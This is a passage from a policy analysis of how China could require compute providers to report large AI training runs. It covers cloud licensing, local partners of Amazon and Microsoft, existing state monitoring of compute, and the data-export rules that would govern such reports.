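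Many of these signs depend on the payment field. A provider that records only the customer's credit code will not notice that an unrelated party is paying the bill, even though its billing department has that information. Requiring the provider to compare the payer with the registered customer would take little work.

Resale needs a separate rule, and the fraud law already has one for SIM cards used in machines such as vehicle trackers. Article 12 requires businesses that buy these cards and sell them inside their own devices to verify the buyers and send the buyers' identities to the phone company, along with sales and stock figures. A compute rule could likewise require resellers to verify their customers and report the same information to the cloud provider that supplies them. Unlike the reseller provisions in the 2024 American proposal, such a rule would keep the information with a Chinese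 provider and a Chinese authority.

### What China would have to amend

China could leave both real-name articles as they are. Any customer large enough to matter has already had to prove its legal identity, and the standard could accept that check for companies with a Chinese credit code. The changes would be additions for customers above the threshold:

- The provider would record the account that pays and what the customer says the compute is for. App stores already have to check the function and purpose of the apps they distribute, so a duty to ask about purpose would not be new to Chinese law.
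- The authority that receives the reports would gain a clear right to look up owners in the central bank's register, and the exemption for small companies would not apply to large compute customers.
- Resellers would verify their own customers and pass the results to the cloud that supplies them.
- The provider would check the customer again at fixed intervals and whenever control of the account changed, whether or not anyone suspected fraud.
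- Foreign customers without a credit code would supply registration documents and name their beneficial owners directly.

MIIT could probably write the rules on payment, purpose, resale and repeat checks itself. Access to the register would need the agreement of the central bank, which runs it to combat money laundering. Drafters should also ask for an explicit definition of a compute provider. The fraud law's identity duty binds "telecommunications business operators and Internet service providers", and a firm that leases out whole racks of servers might say it is neither.

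The reports would also need their own legal basis. Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, officials may use information they obtain through cybersecurity supervision only to protect cybersecurity, and those who use it for anything else face disciplinary action. An official who took a customer's name from a cybersecurity inspection and put it in a training-run report could be breaking that rule even if China never shared the report abroad.

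## Deciding who must report: cloud licences and foreign clouds run by local partners

The duties described so far fall on "the provider". Alibaba is clearly the provider of its own cloud, because it signs the contract, runs the service and owns the brand. In other Chinese clouds, these roles are split between companies. A customer of Amazon's cloud in Beijing signs with a Chinese company called Sinnet, which runs Amazon's technology on servers that may belong to someone else. If a standard assigns duties only to "the provider", each company could argue that the duty belongs to another, or two of them could report the same training run.

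### What a cloud licence requires

China treats renting out computing power as a telecom business. The main licence, for internet data centres, is called B11 after its number in the official catalogue of telecom services. According to CBL Translations, it lets the holder lease out server rooms, servers, virtual storage or cloud hosting. Cloud companies also need permission for "internet resource collaboration", which covers computing and storage supplied on demand. Microsoft reported that the operator of its Chinese cloud obtained this permission in August 2017, when the requirement was new.

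The entry conditions are light, judging by *Breaking barriers*, a guide from the law firm White & Case. A company needs registered capital of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) to operate nationwide, or 1 million yuan to operate in one province. It also needs suitable staff and equipment, though it may lease the equipment, and MIIT or its local branch inspects both on site. A fairly small company that owns no servers can therefore be the legally responsible operator of a large cluster.

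Once in business, the operator must verify its customers, protect its network under a state security grading scheme and report cybersecurity incidents. Chambers' *Cloud Computing 2025* (2025) explains that since November 2025 the reporting deadline has been four hours, or one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. Either the cloud company or its customer may have to report, depending on which is the victim. A training run has no victim, so a standard needs another way to decide who reports.

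Beijing is used to instructing licence holders. In 2017, Sinnet, Amazon's partner in China, told users of Amazon's cloud that it would shut down services if it found them using unapproved VPNs, which people use to reach blocked foreign websites. A Sinnet employee said the company was acting on government instructions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon China partner Sinnet tells user to stop using illegal VPNs*.

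### Foreign ownership and the pilot areas

China restricted foreign investment in companies that held these licences. Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits* notes that some licences were closed to companies with foreign investors and others had a 50 per cent cap on foreign investment. White & Case lists only two exceptions for data centres: certain businesses based in Hainan, and investors from Hong Kong or Macau, who could hold up to half of a licensed company.

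Foreign investors found two ways around the limits. Cloud companies usually licensed their brand and technology to a Chinese licence holder and collected fees. Other investors bought the buildings and servers through a Chinese subsidiary, then leased them to a licensed company owned by Chinese founders or their nominees. Contracts gave the foreign investor control of that company and much of the economic benefit. Lawyers call such a company a variable interest entity, or VIE.

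In April 2024, MIIT announced that it would remove the foreign ownership limits for data centres and several other telecom services in four pilot areas: Beijing, Shenzhen, most of Hainan, and two districts of Shanghai. A foreign-owned company must locate its data centre in the pilot area where it is registered, but may serve customers throughout China. It receives a "pilot approval", which White & Case expects to last five years and have the same legal effect as an ordinary licence.

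Progress was slow at first. MIIT approved 13 companies in February 2025, and White & Case believed that none of them was a data-centre operator. In *Data Centers*, Li (2025) described the regulators as cautious. Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026) reported that the total had reached 166 by June 2026. That total also includes companies offering internet access and information services, so it is a poor guide to how many foreign-owned data centres exist. Analysts quoted in Communications Today's *China opens telecom pilot programmes to foreign firms amid US curbs* expected the programmes to have a limited effect on the domestic market.

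In *China's Telecom Evolution*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected the pilot to let companies such as Amazon operate in these areas without a local partner. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have done so. Amazon would still need a partner for its second Chinese region, which is in Ningxia, outside the pilot areas.

### How the local partners run Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Sinnet operates Amazon's Beijing cloud region, and Western Cloud Data, also known as NWCD, operates the one in Ningxia. Sinnet (2025) states in its customer agreement that it provides the service itself and that Amazon's companies are only "Technical Providers", not parties to the contract. Sinnet checks customers' identities, bills them and collects payment. Corporate customers need a Chinese business licence to register, and an account from Amazon's global cloud does not work in China, as AWS's *Amazon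 Web Services FAQs* explains.

Sinnet also holds the account data. According to its privacy policy (Sinnet, 2024), this includes contact details, identity numbers of the customer's network security staff, payment information and records of use. Sinnet stores personal information in China but may share it with Amazon's companies, which may use it only for technical and customer support. The policy covers personal information, so it does not show how much of a corporate customer's chip use Amazon's staff outside China can see.

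Ownership of the hardware is less clear. In 2017, Sinnet agreed to buy parts of Amazon's Chinese cloud business for up to 2 billion yuan, then about $301 million. Amazon said it was selling only "certain physical assets" and would keep the intellectual property, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Amazon is selling parts of its cloud business in China*. Sinnet's *2025 年年度报告* (2026) discloses that those assets have since reached the end of their term and that Sinnet has disposed of them, which reduced its 2025 cloud earnings by about 106 million yuan. The 2017 sale therefore doesn't show who owns the servers today. The customer agreement describes them as "within our control", which would also be true of leased machines.

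Microsoft's arrangement is similar. Shanghai Blue Cloud, a subsidiary of the data-centre company 21Vianet, operates and sells Azure in China as a physically separate service, using technology licensed from Microsoft. Enterprise customers sign with 21Vianet. Microsoft says some also sign a commercial contract with a sales partner, so a third company may hold some of the price and payment records.

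### A carmaker rents chips in Beijing

Suppose an American carmaker's Chinese subsidiary rents 4,000 of the chips in the sample report from Amazon's Beijing region for 90 days to train a driver-assistance model. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold. Carmakers are a real market for this cloud, and Sinnet's annual report describes a dedicated Beijing zone for them that opened in April 2025.

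The table shows which companies each government could order to report if it passed a suitable rule.

| Company | Could Beijing order it? | Could Washington order it? | What it knows about the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinnet | Yes | Only through conditions on chips or technology | Customer, payments, chips and dates |
| Amazon's technical company in Beijing | Yes | Indirectly, through Amazon | What it needs for support |
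| Amazon in the United States | Not directly | Yes | Uncertain |
| Carmaker's Chinese subsidiary | Yes | Indirectly, through its parent | Everything, including the purpose |
| Carmaker in the United States | Not directly | Yes | What its subsidiary tells it |

Beijing's position is simple because both companies that hold the information are Chinese. Sinnet can fill in most of the sample report from its own records, and the carmaker's subsidiary can supply the purpose and the security measures for the model's weights.

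The American government has no direct authority over Sinnet, the company with the best records. The reseller provisions in the 2024 American proposal would not obviously have covered Sinnet, because it runs the service itself rather than buying capacity from Amazon to resell. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets investigators demand data that an American cloud company controls abroad, but only with a warrant or other legal order for a particular case. It therefore could not support routine reports on every large customer.

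Chip licences give Washington more leverage. If the 4,000 chips were H200s exported under the January 2026 rule, the carmaker's subsidiary should be on the list of remote users that the exporter gave BIS. If the region used Chinese chips, or American ones that needed no licence when they arrived, BIS would have no such list.

Both governments have power over the carmaker. Beijing could order the subsidiary to report, and Washington could order the parent to obtain the same facts from it. The subsidiary might then need Chinese approval before its data could go to an American authority, and Chambers warns that approval can be slow. The carmaker could be penalised in one country for obeying the other.

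Neither government could easily reach a foreign supplier that used the carmaker's account. Suppose engineers at a German software company train the model. Sinnet's agreement treats them as "End Users", for whom the carmaker is responsible, and Sinnet needs no contract with them. Both governments would have to learn about the German company from the carmaker, so a standard should require account holders to name any outside company that trains a model on their account.

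The carmaker could also split the run evenly between the Beijing and Ningxia regions, so that Sinnet and Western Cloud Data each saw a total below the EU threshold. One account can cover both regions, and Sinnet's agreement gives Western Cloud Data access to the customer's account information. The two companies are therefore well placed to add up the customer's use, but a standard would have to require them to do so.

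### Choosing the reporting party

The **licence holder** is the obvious choice to report the carmaker's run. MIIT knows who holds the licences and can make reporting a condition of keeping one. The licence holder has also usually verified the customer and sent the bill. Beijing would not have to give a foreign company any role in supervising Chinese customers.

But the holder of a licence does not always know who is using the chips. Sinnet, for example, runs Amazon's region and also rents out more than 4,000 petaflops of its own computing power, roughly equal to 4,000 of the sample chips if Sinnet counts 16-bit operations. It also operates more than 86,000 server racks, including those at a campus in Tianjin that mainly serves large internet companies. When a customer puts its own servers in those racks, Sinnet may know little more than how much space and electricity they use. If that customer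 is itself a cloud company, two companies hold licences for the same chips, and only the customer knows who is training a model on them.

A rule tied to the licence would probably also miss companies that train models on their own chips, since they lease nothing to anyone. In a VIE, the licence holder could be a company with few operations of its own that depends on its foreign investor for the usage figures.

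**Brand owner.** Amazon and Microsoft have the engineers to measure large workloads, and Washington can give them orders directly. They might also notice a carmaker renting chips in several countries, but they would have to match its separate Chinese account to its global one. However, the brand owner is not a party to the Chinese contract and has no general right to the customer's records. A brand-owner rule would also make Amazon report on Chinese carmakers that use the Beijing region, which the Chinese government is very unlikely to accept. A local partner could also escape the rule by selling the same technology under its own name.

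The standard could require the **hardware owner** to report. Inspectors can count chips, American export rules already attach duties to them, and this option would cover a company that trains on its own cluster. It works badly where the owner is a finance company that leases out servers and never learns who uses them. If that company were in Singapore, neither Beijing nor Washington could easily order it to report. Owners could also divide a cluster among several companies to keep each one below the chip threshold.

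A better rule would require reports from the company that agrees to supply the compute to the customer, whatever licence it holds. The hardware owner and any technical partner would have to give that company the figures it needs. A company training on its own chips would report itself. Under this rule, Sinnet would report the carmaker's run, 21Vianet would report runs on Azure, and a cloud company using Sinnet's Tianjin racks would report its own customers. Sales partners and resellers would pass their customers' details to the company that runs the service and would not file reports themselves.

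This definition would still work if Amazon opened a wholly owned data centre in a pilot area, but the legal conflict would be worse. The reporting company would be a Chinese subsidiary, which Beijing could order directly and Washington could reach through its parent. The standard should therefore also require reports to go first to the authority where the chips are, and bar other governments from demanding the same records from the parent company. That would be a real concession by Washington, which could get those records through an American parent much more easily than it can get Sinnet's.

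## Detecting large training runs: what the Chinese state already sees

Chinese officials know roughly how much AI compute the country has and where it is. They know much less about who is renting it, and none of the systems they have built so far seems to show when a particular customer is training a large model. A Chinese negotiator might object that Beijing doesn't need training-run reports because the state already watches its data centres, but that is only about half right.

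A data centre's installed capacity is the chips in the building, and rented capacity is what a customer has booked. An authority can know both, and how heavily the chips are used, without knowing whether the customer is training a model.

### The national computing network

Most of China's demand for compute is in the east, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Compute", a plan to steer new data centres towards eight hubs. Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou have one each, and the others include the areas around Beijing and Shanghai. The plan has since grown into a national integrated computing network, which would let a company in Shanghai use chips in Ningxia over fast dedicated lines. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 commits the government to both projects, according to People's Daily's *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026).

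China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute in June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to official figures reported by Xinhua. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second, the combined speed of 1,000 of the chips in the sample report. China had also built more than 70 transmission lines between hubs and other key areas. MIIT's plan for the sector sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030.

An operator has to know which chips a distant centre has, and whether they are free, before sending work there. The monitoring systems exist mainly to provide that information, so they record the supply of compute in more detail than its use.

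### Registers and platforms

MIIT keeps a register of computing centres. Companies must list each centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, or 250 kilowatts in all, according to a notice from Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2025). A top-end AI chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server, so a centre with about 190 of them is big enough to register. The 750 chips that reach the threshold in the American remote access rule would draw about four times as much power.

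In spring 2025 three agencies, including MIIT and the National Data Administration, also ran a national compute census. Shanghai's census notice covered sites that companies had built, were building or planned. The questions covered investment, computing capacity, the number of chips, the share of them made in China and the proportion of racks in use. The notice does not mention customers or what they were computing. It also banned companies from leaking or selling the census data, which suggests that Beijing is protective even of site totals.

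In January 2026 MIIT ordered automatic monitoring of compute in all 31 provinces and at "key" compute companies by the end of the year, with checks on data quality, according to Huanqiu's *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026). The data go to the China Computing Platform, a national system that MIIT guides. Ten provinces had connected by August 2025, and Xinhua reported in September 2026 that all 31 had. The announcement did not include the number of key companies that had connected.

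The platform also runs a marketplace with more than 10,000 registered business users and over 200 providers. Officials could in principle see who buys what there, but a lab that wants 10,000 chips for three months would probably negotiate directly with a cloud company.

The National Data Administration has a separate test platform for monitoring and scheduling, which covered 1,450 EFLOPS in August 2026, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the June total, although the two figures may not count the same things. More than 20 organisations that schedule compute have joined, including the National Supercomputing Internet, which pools 250,000 graphics processors, according to TMTPost's *国家超算互联网入驻国家数据局算力网监测调度试验验证平台* (2026). Scheduling a job requires knowing who submitted it and how many chips it needs, so the platform could come close to showing rented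 capacity for the jobs its members place.

### The scheme for connecting computing centres

MIIT also plans to link centres that belong to different companies. Its *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for interconnection, calls for common technical standards and identifiers by 2026 and basic nationwide interconnection by 2028. Each pool of compute receives a code that describes its owner, industry, location, type and specification, but the code has no field for the customer.

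The scheme consists of one national node plus regional and industry nodes. By mid-2026 MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes. Under the construction plan, each node has a security monitoring system that collects business information in real time from compute suppliers, platforms, schedulers and applications. Of the Chinese systems, this one could most easily become a detector of training runs. If the application data identified the customer and the type of job, a node could detect a customer training on thousands of chips, but the plan does not define the data in that much detail.

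The main limit is coverage. The action plan concerns "public" compute, meaning capacity that owners offer to others, and a company with a private cluster has no obvious reason to join. Local platforms have a similar limit. Shanghai's data bureau (2026) invited providers to apply to join the city's platform, and only those that joined had to report the type and size of their compute. Companies that wanted to rent through the platform needed a definite use for the compute and a plan for research or applications. The city therefore learns something about why customers want compute, but only from those who choose to rent this way.

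### How far the totals can be trusted

At the sample chip's speed, the official total equals about 2.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk's independent estimate for chips inside China was 1.8 million, with a range of about 1.1 to 3 million, so the official figure is at least plausible. The two figures may not cover the same chips, because ChinaTalk included about 450,000 smuggled ones, whose owners have good reason to leave them out of a government census.

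Older official figures are harder to reconcile with recent ones. Officials put AI compute at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to Huanqiu's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* (2025). The growth rate announced in 2026 implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025, nearly nine times as much after six months. No construction programme could add capacity that fast, so officials almost certainly changed how they count. A standard that used Chinese capacity figures would have to specify the number format and the types of chip included.

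Local governments have reasons to report high numbers. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, wants to become a "world compute valley" and sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, according to Lian (2026). It reports 125 EFLOPS, of which 96 per cent is AI compute. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, which is in the same city, comes to about 80 EFLOPS, so Hohhot's total is believable. No city is known to have falsified its compute figures, but Shanghai thought the risk serious enough to warn that it would trace bad data to those responsible.

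A city that wants investment may count chips that are not yet working, while a company with a large training run to hide would probably report too few chips or call the work something else. Checks that catch overcounting would not necessarily catch concealment.

Idle centres add to the confusion, partly because of how officials measure use. An official Chinese glossary defines a data centre's "utilisation" as the number of racks in use divided by the total, so a rack of servers that are switched on but idle counts as used. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built compute was idle. The market has since tightened. An executive at a national supercomputing node in Zhengzhou told Guiyang Daily (*织就算力一张网*, 2026) that better scheduling had raised the network's use from under half to full load. Tencent's cloud chief told China Securities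 Journal (2026) that the company was persistently short of compute.

Idle chips make installed capacity a poor guide to training runs. A city with 50,000 chips might host several frontier-scale runs or none. MIIT's automated monitoring may measure how heavily chips are used, and Xiamen's platform specification (2025) requires daily reports of "business indicators". But even a perfect measure of chip use would not distinguish training from inference.

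### What data-centre operators already send the ministry

The oldest feeds, which are unrelated to AI, come from data-centre licensing. Since a 2012 notice, MIIT has required applicants to build systems for filing websites, managing network resources and policing content, and to connect these systems to the regulators' own.

Operators use these systems to report their machine rooms, internet addresses and customers. Each customer's entry contains its name and identity number, a contact person for network security, and the addresses, bandwidth and rack space it uses. The systems also record internet traffic so officials can find whoever is behind an illegal website and have the operator block it.

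These feeds are the best evidence for the claim that Beijing already has the visibility it needs, because they link a named customer to a particular building. But they cover rented space and connections, and contain little information about chips. Forty racks could hold AI servers or ordinary storage. A customer that rents chips through a cloud may show up only as a few internet addresses. During training, chips exchange results over the cluster's internal network, which internet traffic monitoring does not cover.

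MIIT could add a field for AI chips without building anything new, but the Cybersecurity Law's limit on reusing supervision data might be an obstacle.

### Model filings, electricity and subsidies

**Model filings** are the only one of these sources that identifies individual models. Under 2023 CAC rules, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Officials can also ask it to explain the source, size and type of its training data. Templates of the application form reportedly include a line for training compute. That line would be the closest thing China has to a training-run report, so a drafter should check whether the current form includes it.

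Developers make the filing when a model is ready for the public, which is too late to warn anyone of the training run. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A lab could therefore train a very large model without filing if the model was for its own research or for customers abroad.

**Electricity** is harder to hide. China's 2023 rules, since revised, required an energy review for projects that would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. A cluster of 750 chips running all year would use about 8.5 million. Inspectors also check sites once they are running, and MIIT wants inspections to cover compute facilities nationwide in 2026 and 2027, according to China Electronics News (2026). In Shanghai, the commission's inspection notice (2026) applies energy limits to sites with more than 800 standard racks, and 800 racks have enough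 power for about 1,500 chips.

These inspections reach some of the clusters that the interconnection scheme leaves out. Shanghai's 2026 inspection list, *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026), includes a Tencent AI computing centre under another company's name. Under MIIT's inspection manual (2024), inspectors look mainly at how much power a site uses and how efficiently. The sample run would use about 28 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days, which would stand out at a site with one user but much less at a large shared campus. Hourly readings might suggest a training run, since one draws power through the night, when most users are asleep, but they would not prove it, because an operator can fill quiet hours with other work.

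**Subsidies** require applicants to give the state information. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) invited companies and institutes to apply for support to develop better computing infrastructure. One listed task was to develop a platform that could train stably on 10,000 chips for at least 30 days. A 30-day run on 10,000 of the sample report's chips would just reach the EU threshold. A successful applicant would therefore give the ministry evidence of a reportable run, but only because it wanted the support.

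Local governments learn about smaller customers through the compute vouchers they issue. Hohhot budgets 50 million yuan a year for these vouchers, about a sixth of what the sample run would cost. State funding can also show officials which type of chip a data centre uses. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, which gives officials a reason to check what these centres install.

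The table sets out what each source can show.

| Source | Installed capacity | Rented capacity | Utilisation | A model in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT register and 2025 census | Yes | No | Racks in use | No |
| China Computing Platform | Yes | Marketplace orders only | Probably | No |
| National Data Administration's platform | About two-thirds of it | Probably, for scheduled jobs | Probably | No sign of it |
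| Interconnection nodes | Public compute only | Probably, for sales through a node | Probably | Possible, depending on the data |
| Operators' older feeds | Rooms and racks | Space and addresses, by customer | No | No |
| Energy reviews and inspections | Power supply | No | Electricity used | At most a hint |
| Model filings | No | No | No | Only after training |
| Subsidy applications | For the project | Sometimes | Sometimes | For funded projects |

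### Checking the sample report

Suppose the sample run takes place in a data centre with 30,000 chips. MIIT would know the address and, if the operator answered the census honestly, the number of chips, but it would not know that one customer had a third of them.

| Technical field | Closest existing record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and number | Census total for the site, with the Chinese-made share | This customer's chips |
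| Site | MIIT register | Nothing for a registered centre |
| Dates | The provider's contract and bills | Any routine notice to the state |
| Purpose | Platform and subsidy applications, later a model filing | A statement before training starts |
| Weight security | Records under the state's network security grading scheme | Anything specific to the model's weights |

Only the site field is complete. Without the dates, MIIT could not tell whether 10,000 chips were used for a week of testing or a year of training.

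The provider already has most of the missing facts, and Chinese law gives the police and state security agencies strong powers to demand them. If officials suspected a particular lab, they could probably reconstruct the sample report within days. But a common standard would require notice even when nobody suspects anything. Beijing already has the visibility it needs for investigations, but mostly lacks what it needs for routine supervision.

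The state's view is weakest when companies train on their own chips. With no outside customer, there is no customer record, rental contract or bill. MIIT's register should list the building, and energy officials should know about its power supply. If the company is on MIIT's list of key compute companies, the platform may also receive its capacity data. But the company does not have to disclose the workload unless it applies for a subsidy or files the finished model. This gap probably covers many of China's largest runs, since the leading cloud companies train their own models. Military computing centres may lie entirely outside the civilian systems.

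The national network could also make training runs split between providers harder to detect. Fang Lei, who heads the compute company Jiuzhang, told China Securities Journal that a developer could buy some compute from Jiuzhang and some from other companies, then use both together over the state's fast network. Fang wants the customer to combine the compute. If this works for training, distance will do less to stop developers from splitting their orders, and no single provider will know the total amount of compute.

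### The missing reporting order

China could close most of the gap with one new order. MIIT is best placed to administer it because it licenses the providers and guides the main platform. The order would apply to anyone who supplies compute, including companies that supply their own.

Reporting would have two stages. When a customer's capacity passed 12 million TPP, the provider would report the customer's credit code, the type and number of chips, the site's entry in the MIIT register and the contract dates. If the provider or customer expected a training run above 10^25 operations, the report would also include the run's purpose and the security measures for the weights. The provider would send an update if the customer extended the run, and would report the actual chip-hours when it ended. MIIT would then combine the reports by credit code across providers and sites.

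Based on the official capacity figure, at most about 2,900 customers could exceed the first threshold at once. If China's capacity reaches 9,800 EFLOPS, that maximum rises to about 13,000, so the order should provide for regular revision.

Providers should report training runs directly to the ministry, because a city that uses its compute figures to attract investment is a poor intermediary. The ministry should keep these reports separate from the statistics that cities compete on. It could check the reports against records from sources other than the provider. Unexplained power use at a private cluster would justify a visit, as would a large new model in the CAC's filings with no matching training run, although the developer might have trained it abroad.

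MIIT could issue most of this as a ministry rule, but without State Council approval such a rule can generally impose fines of no more than 100,000 yuan, which is small compared with a contract worth about 294 million yuan. The threat of losing their licence would make up for the small fines in the case of providers. But a lab that trains only on its own chips may have no data-centre licence to lose, so covering it properly would take a State Council regulation or a new article in a national law.

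## Deciding whether the records may leave China

A compliance officer at a Chinese cloud company would have to classify each field of the sample report before sending it abroad. Chinese law has separate export rules for personal information, important data, core data and state secrets, and one field can fall under several of them. It also bans giving any data, whatever its class, to foreign courts or police without approval.

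### The people named in a report

Most of the sample report is not personal information, because the registered company name, credit code and corporate bank account identify a company. The beneficial-owner field names people, as would a contact-person field if the standard added one.

The PIPL offers three main export routes. The CAC can assess the transfer, the exporter can sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it, or an approved body can certify the transfer. The CAC's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) exempted many smaller exporters from all three. Whether a company qualifies depends on how many people's data it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year, and on whether the data are "sensitive", meaning that a leak could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property.

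| People whose data the company has exported this year | Ordinary information | Sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No route needed | Contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | No route needed | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Contract or certification | Security assessment |
| More than 1 million | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Suppose a cloud has 300 customers large enough to report, each with one contact person and four beneficial owners, the maximum if each owner must hold at least 25 per cent. Their records would cover 1,500 people, below the 100,000 at which sending ordinary personal information abroad needs a legal transfer route. A national set of 2,900 customers would cover 14,500 people. Even if every customer were replaced each quarter, the yearly total would be 58,000, still below the threshold.

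Including identity numbers in the records changes the result. The Beijing free-trade zone's 2025 data-export list classifies them as sensitive in the car industry. In banking, it classifies a beneficial owner's name, birth date and address as ordinary, but copies of identity documents and details of what the person beneficially owns as sensitive. Exporting even a small amount of sensitive information requires a contract or certification, as Han Kun's *数据跨境流动新规正式生效* (2024) points out. Exporting it for the 14,500 people in the national set would require a security assessment.

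The contract route suits companies better than governments. Chinese law governs the CAC's template contract, and the recipient must accept supervision by Chinese regulators. The US Commerce Department would be very unlikely to sign such a contract. If identity numbers were replaced with codes like those of the national network ID, the field would probably no longer count as sensitive personal information. The codes would still be personal information, because the Chinese authority could trace them to a person.

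The volume thresholds also help less than they seem to. They do not apply to operators of critical information infrastructure, which generally need a security assessment to export any personal information. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that regulators, not companies, decide what counts as such infrastructure. Beijing publishes no list, but the biggest clouds are obvious candidates. For other companies, the count toward the thresholds includes most of their other exports of personal information, although the 2024 provisions exclude data needed to fulfil a contract with the person concerned, such as an order from a foreign online shop. A cloud that sends a lot of user data abroad for other purposes may therefore have passed 100,000 people before it files any reports.

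If MIIT collected the reports and forwarded them itself, the thresholds would not matter. Article 36 of the PIPL requires a security assessment before a state body sends personal information abroad, however few people it concerns.

Exporters below the thresholds still have to inform the people whose data they send abroad and, in most cases, obtain their separate consent. *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security and Important Data* (Zhou, Gao and Zhao, 2026) describes how police penalised Dior's Shanghai company after a leak, partly because it had sent customers' data to France without a valid route or separate consent. A Chinese law requiring training-run reports would probably remove the need for consent, but a foreign standard alone would not.

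Each field must also pass the CAC's necessity test. According to DLA Piper's *China* (2025), the data must be directly related to the purpose and limited to the minimum, and the exporter may keep them only as long as the purpose requires. Luo's *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (2026) describes a hotel company that won approval for its transfer but not for certain fields, sent those fields anyway and was fined. A property company that had used no route received only a warning. In June 2026 Shanghai's regulator fined a travel platform 10 million yuan for going beyond its approval.

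A standard that required owners' home addresses, as Egan and Heim proposed, would risk this kind of refusal. The shorter list in the sample report is more likely to be accepted.

### What makes data important

Passing the personal-information test does not clear a field for export. Liu Jinrui (2024) argues in *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善* that the exemptions waive only the checks that protect individuals, and that the boundary between personal information and important data remains unclear. A list of owners could be exempt from the personal-information rules and still fall under the important-data rules.

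The DSL leaves the definition of important data to later rules. Article 62 of the State Council's network data regulation, in force since January 2025, defines them as data that concern a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale, and whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety.

The national standard GB/T 43697-2024 turns that definition into a grading scheme. Data that could directly harm national security are important if the harm would be moderate and core if it would be serious. Data that could harm the economy, public order or the public interest are important only if the harm would be serious, and core only if it would be especially serious. Data that could harm only a company or an individual are "general", the lowest class, however severe the harm.

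An annex lists factors that can make data important, and one is enough. Several could apply to compute:

- the physical protection of key sites, or locations that are not public;
- China's scientific strength and international competitiveness;
- the core hardware and supply chains of critical information infrastructure;
- unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of key companies, where they reflect a major part of the economy;
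- the security of artificial intelligence.

The standard is voluntary, and its factors are broad enough to cover almost anything about a large AI company. In practice, a lot depends on the catalogues that ministries and local governments use to specify what counts as important in their sector or region.

### The telecom catalogue

No catalogue is specific to AI compute, but MIIT's guide for the telecom sector, YD/T 3867, already covers data centres and clouds. The approval draft applies to companies with telecom licences, including data-centre operators. Its strictest rules are for "key" facilities, which include any data centre or cloud platform with at least 500 petabytes of storage or 10,000 server racks. A system can also count as key if it has a high security grade and its operator is worth at least 10 billion yuan. A standards catalogue lists the final version, YD/T 3867-2024, as valid.

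For key facilities, the draft classes several kinds of data as important:

- construction plans and detailed data on the buildings that house the machines;
- performance figures;
- purchases of important equipment;
- data on resources, operation and maintenance;
- data showing how well the facility is protected.

A report that a customer is using 10,000 chips of a given type at a given site contains some information about both performance and resources. But under the guide, data affecting only the telecom company itself are generally not important, and one customer's order might fit that description.

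The rack threshold is a poor measure of AI capacity. A site with 30,000 of the sample chips needs about 39 megawatts, which equals 15,600 of the 2.5-kilowatt racks that MIIT uses in its register and is far above the threshold. But a rack built for AI servers might hold 32 chips, so the site could have fewer than 1,000 actual racks, which is far below the threshold. This ambiguity matters mainly for specialist AI data centres, because the largest clouds would probably qualify through their storage or market value.

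A lab that trains on its own chips may have no telecom licence, which would put it outside this guide. MIIT's industrial guide, YD/T 4981-2024, could apply instead. Zhou and colleagues report that it covers software and IT services and has criteria for AI security and industrial competitiveness. Two companies could therefore assess the same facts about a training run under different guides.

### When no authority has classified the data

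The CAC's guidance of May 2025 protects companies that cannot tell whether their data are important, but it treats identification and export differently.

A company is not penalised for failing to identify important data if its sector has no published standard and no authority has told it to identify any. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) calls this a safe harbour. A licensed cloud provider can hardly rely on it, because the telecom sector has a published standard.

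The export rule is more lenient. Under Article 2 of the March 2024 provisions, a company has to seek an assessment of important data only if an authority has told it that the data are important or has published them as important. It is unclear whether MIIT's guide meets that condition. Alibaba could argue that the guide describes broad categories and does not designate a particular training-run report. MIIT could answer that the guide is a publication, and that Alibaba should have filed the matching records in its own catalogue of important data.

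The protection can also end at any time. Once an authority notifies the company, the company has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to keep exporting the records. A reporting scheme that had worked for a year could then lose its most useful fields.

Important data can leave China if the CAC approves the export. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 44 assessments involving important data, of which seven, or 16 per cent, failed, according to SESEC's *Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies*. Companies wanted to export 509 individual data items, and the CAC approved 325, leaving 36 per cent without approval. These were presumably business transfers to affiliates and partners, so approval would probably be less likely for records going to a rival government.

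One approval lasts three years and can cover a continuing flow of reports, so a provider would not have to apply again for each training run. But the provider would have to keep to the approved fields, recipients and purposes.

### Billing record or strategic data

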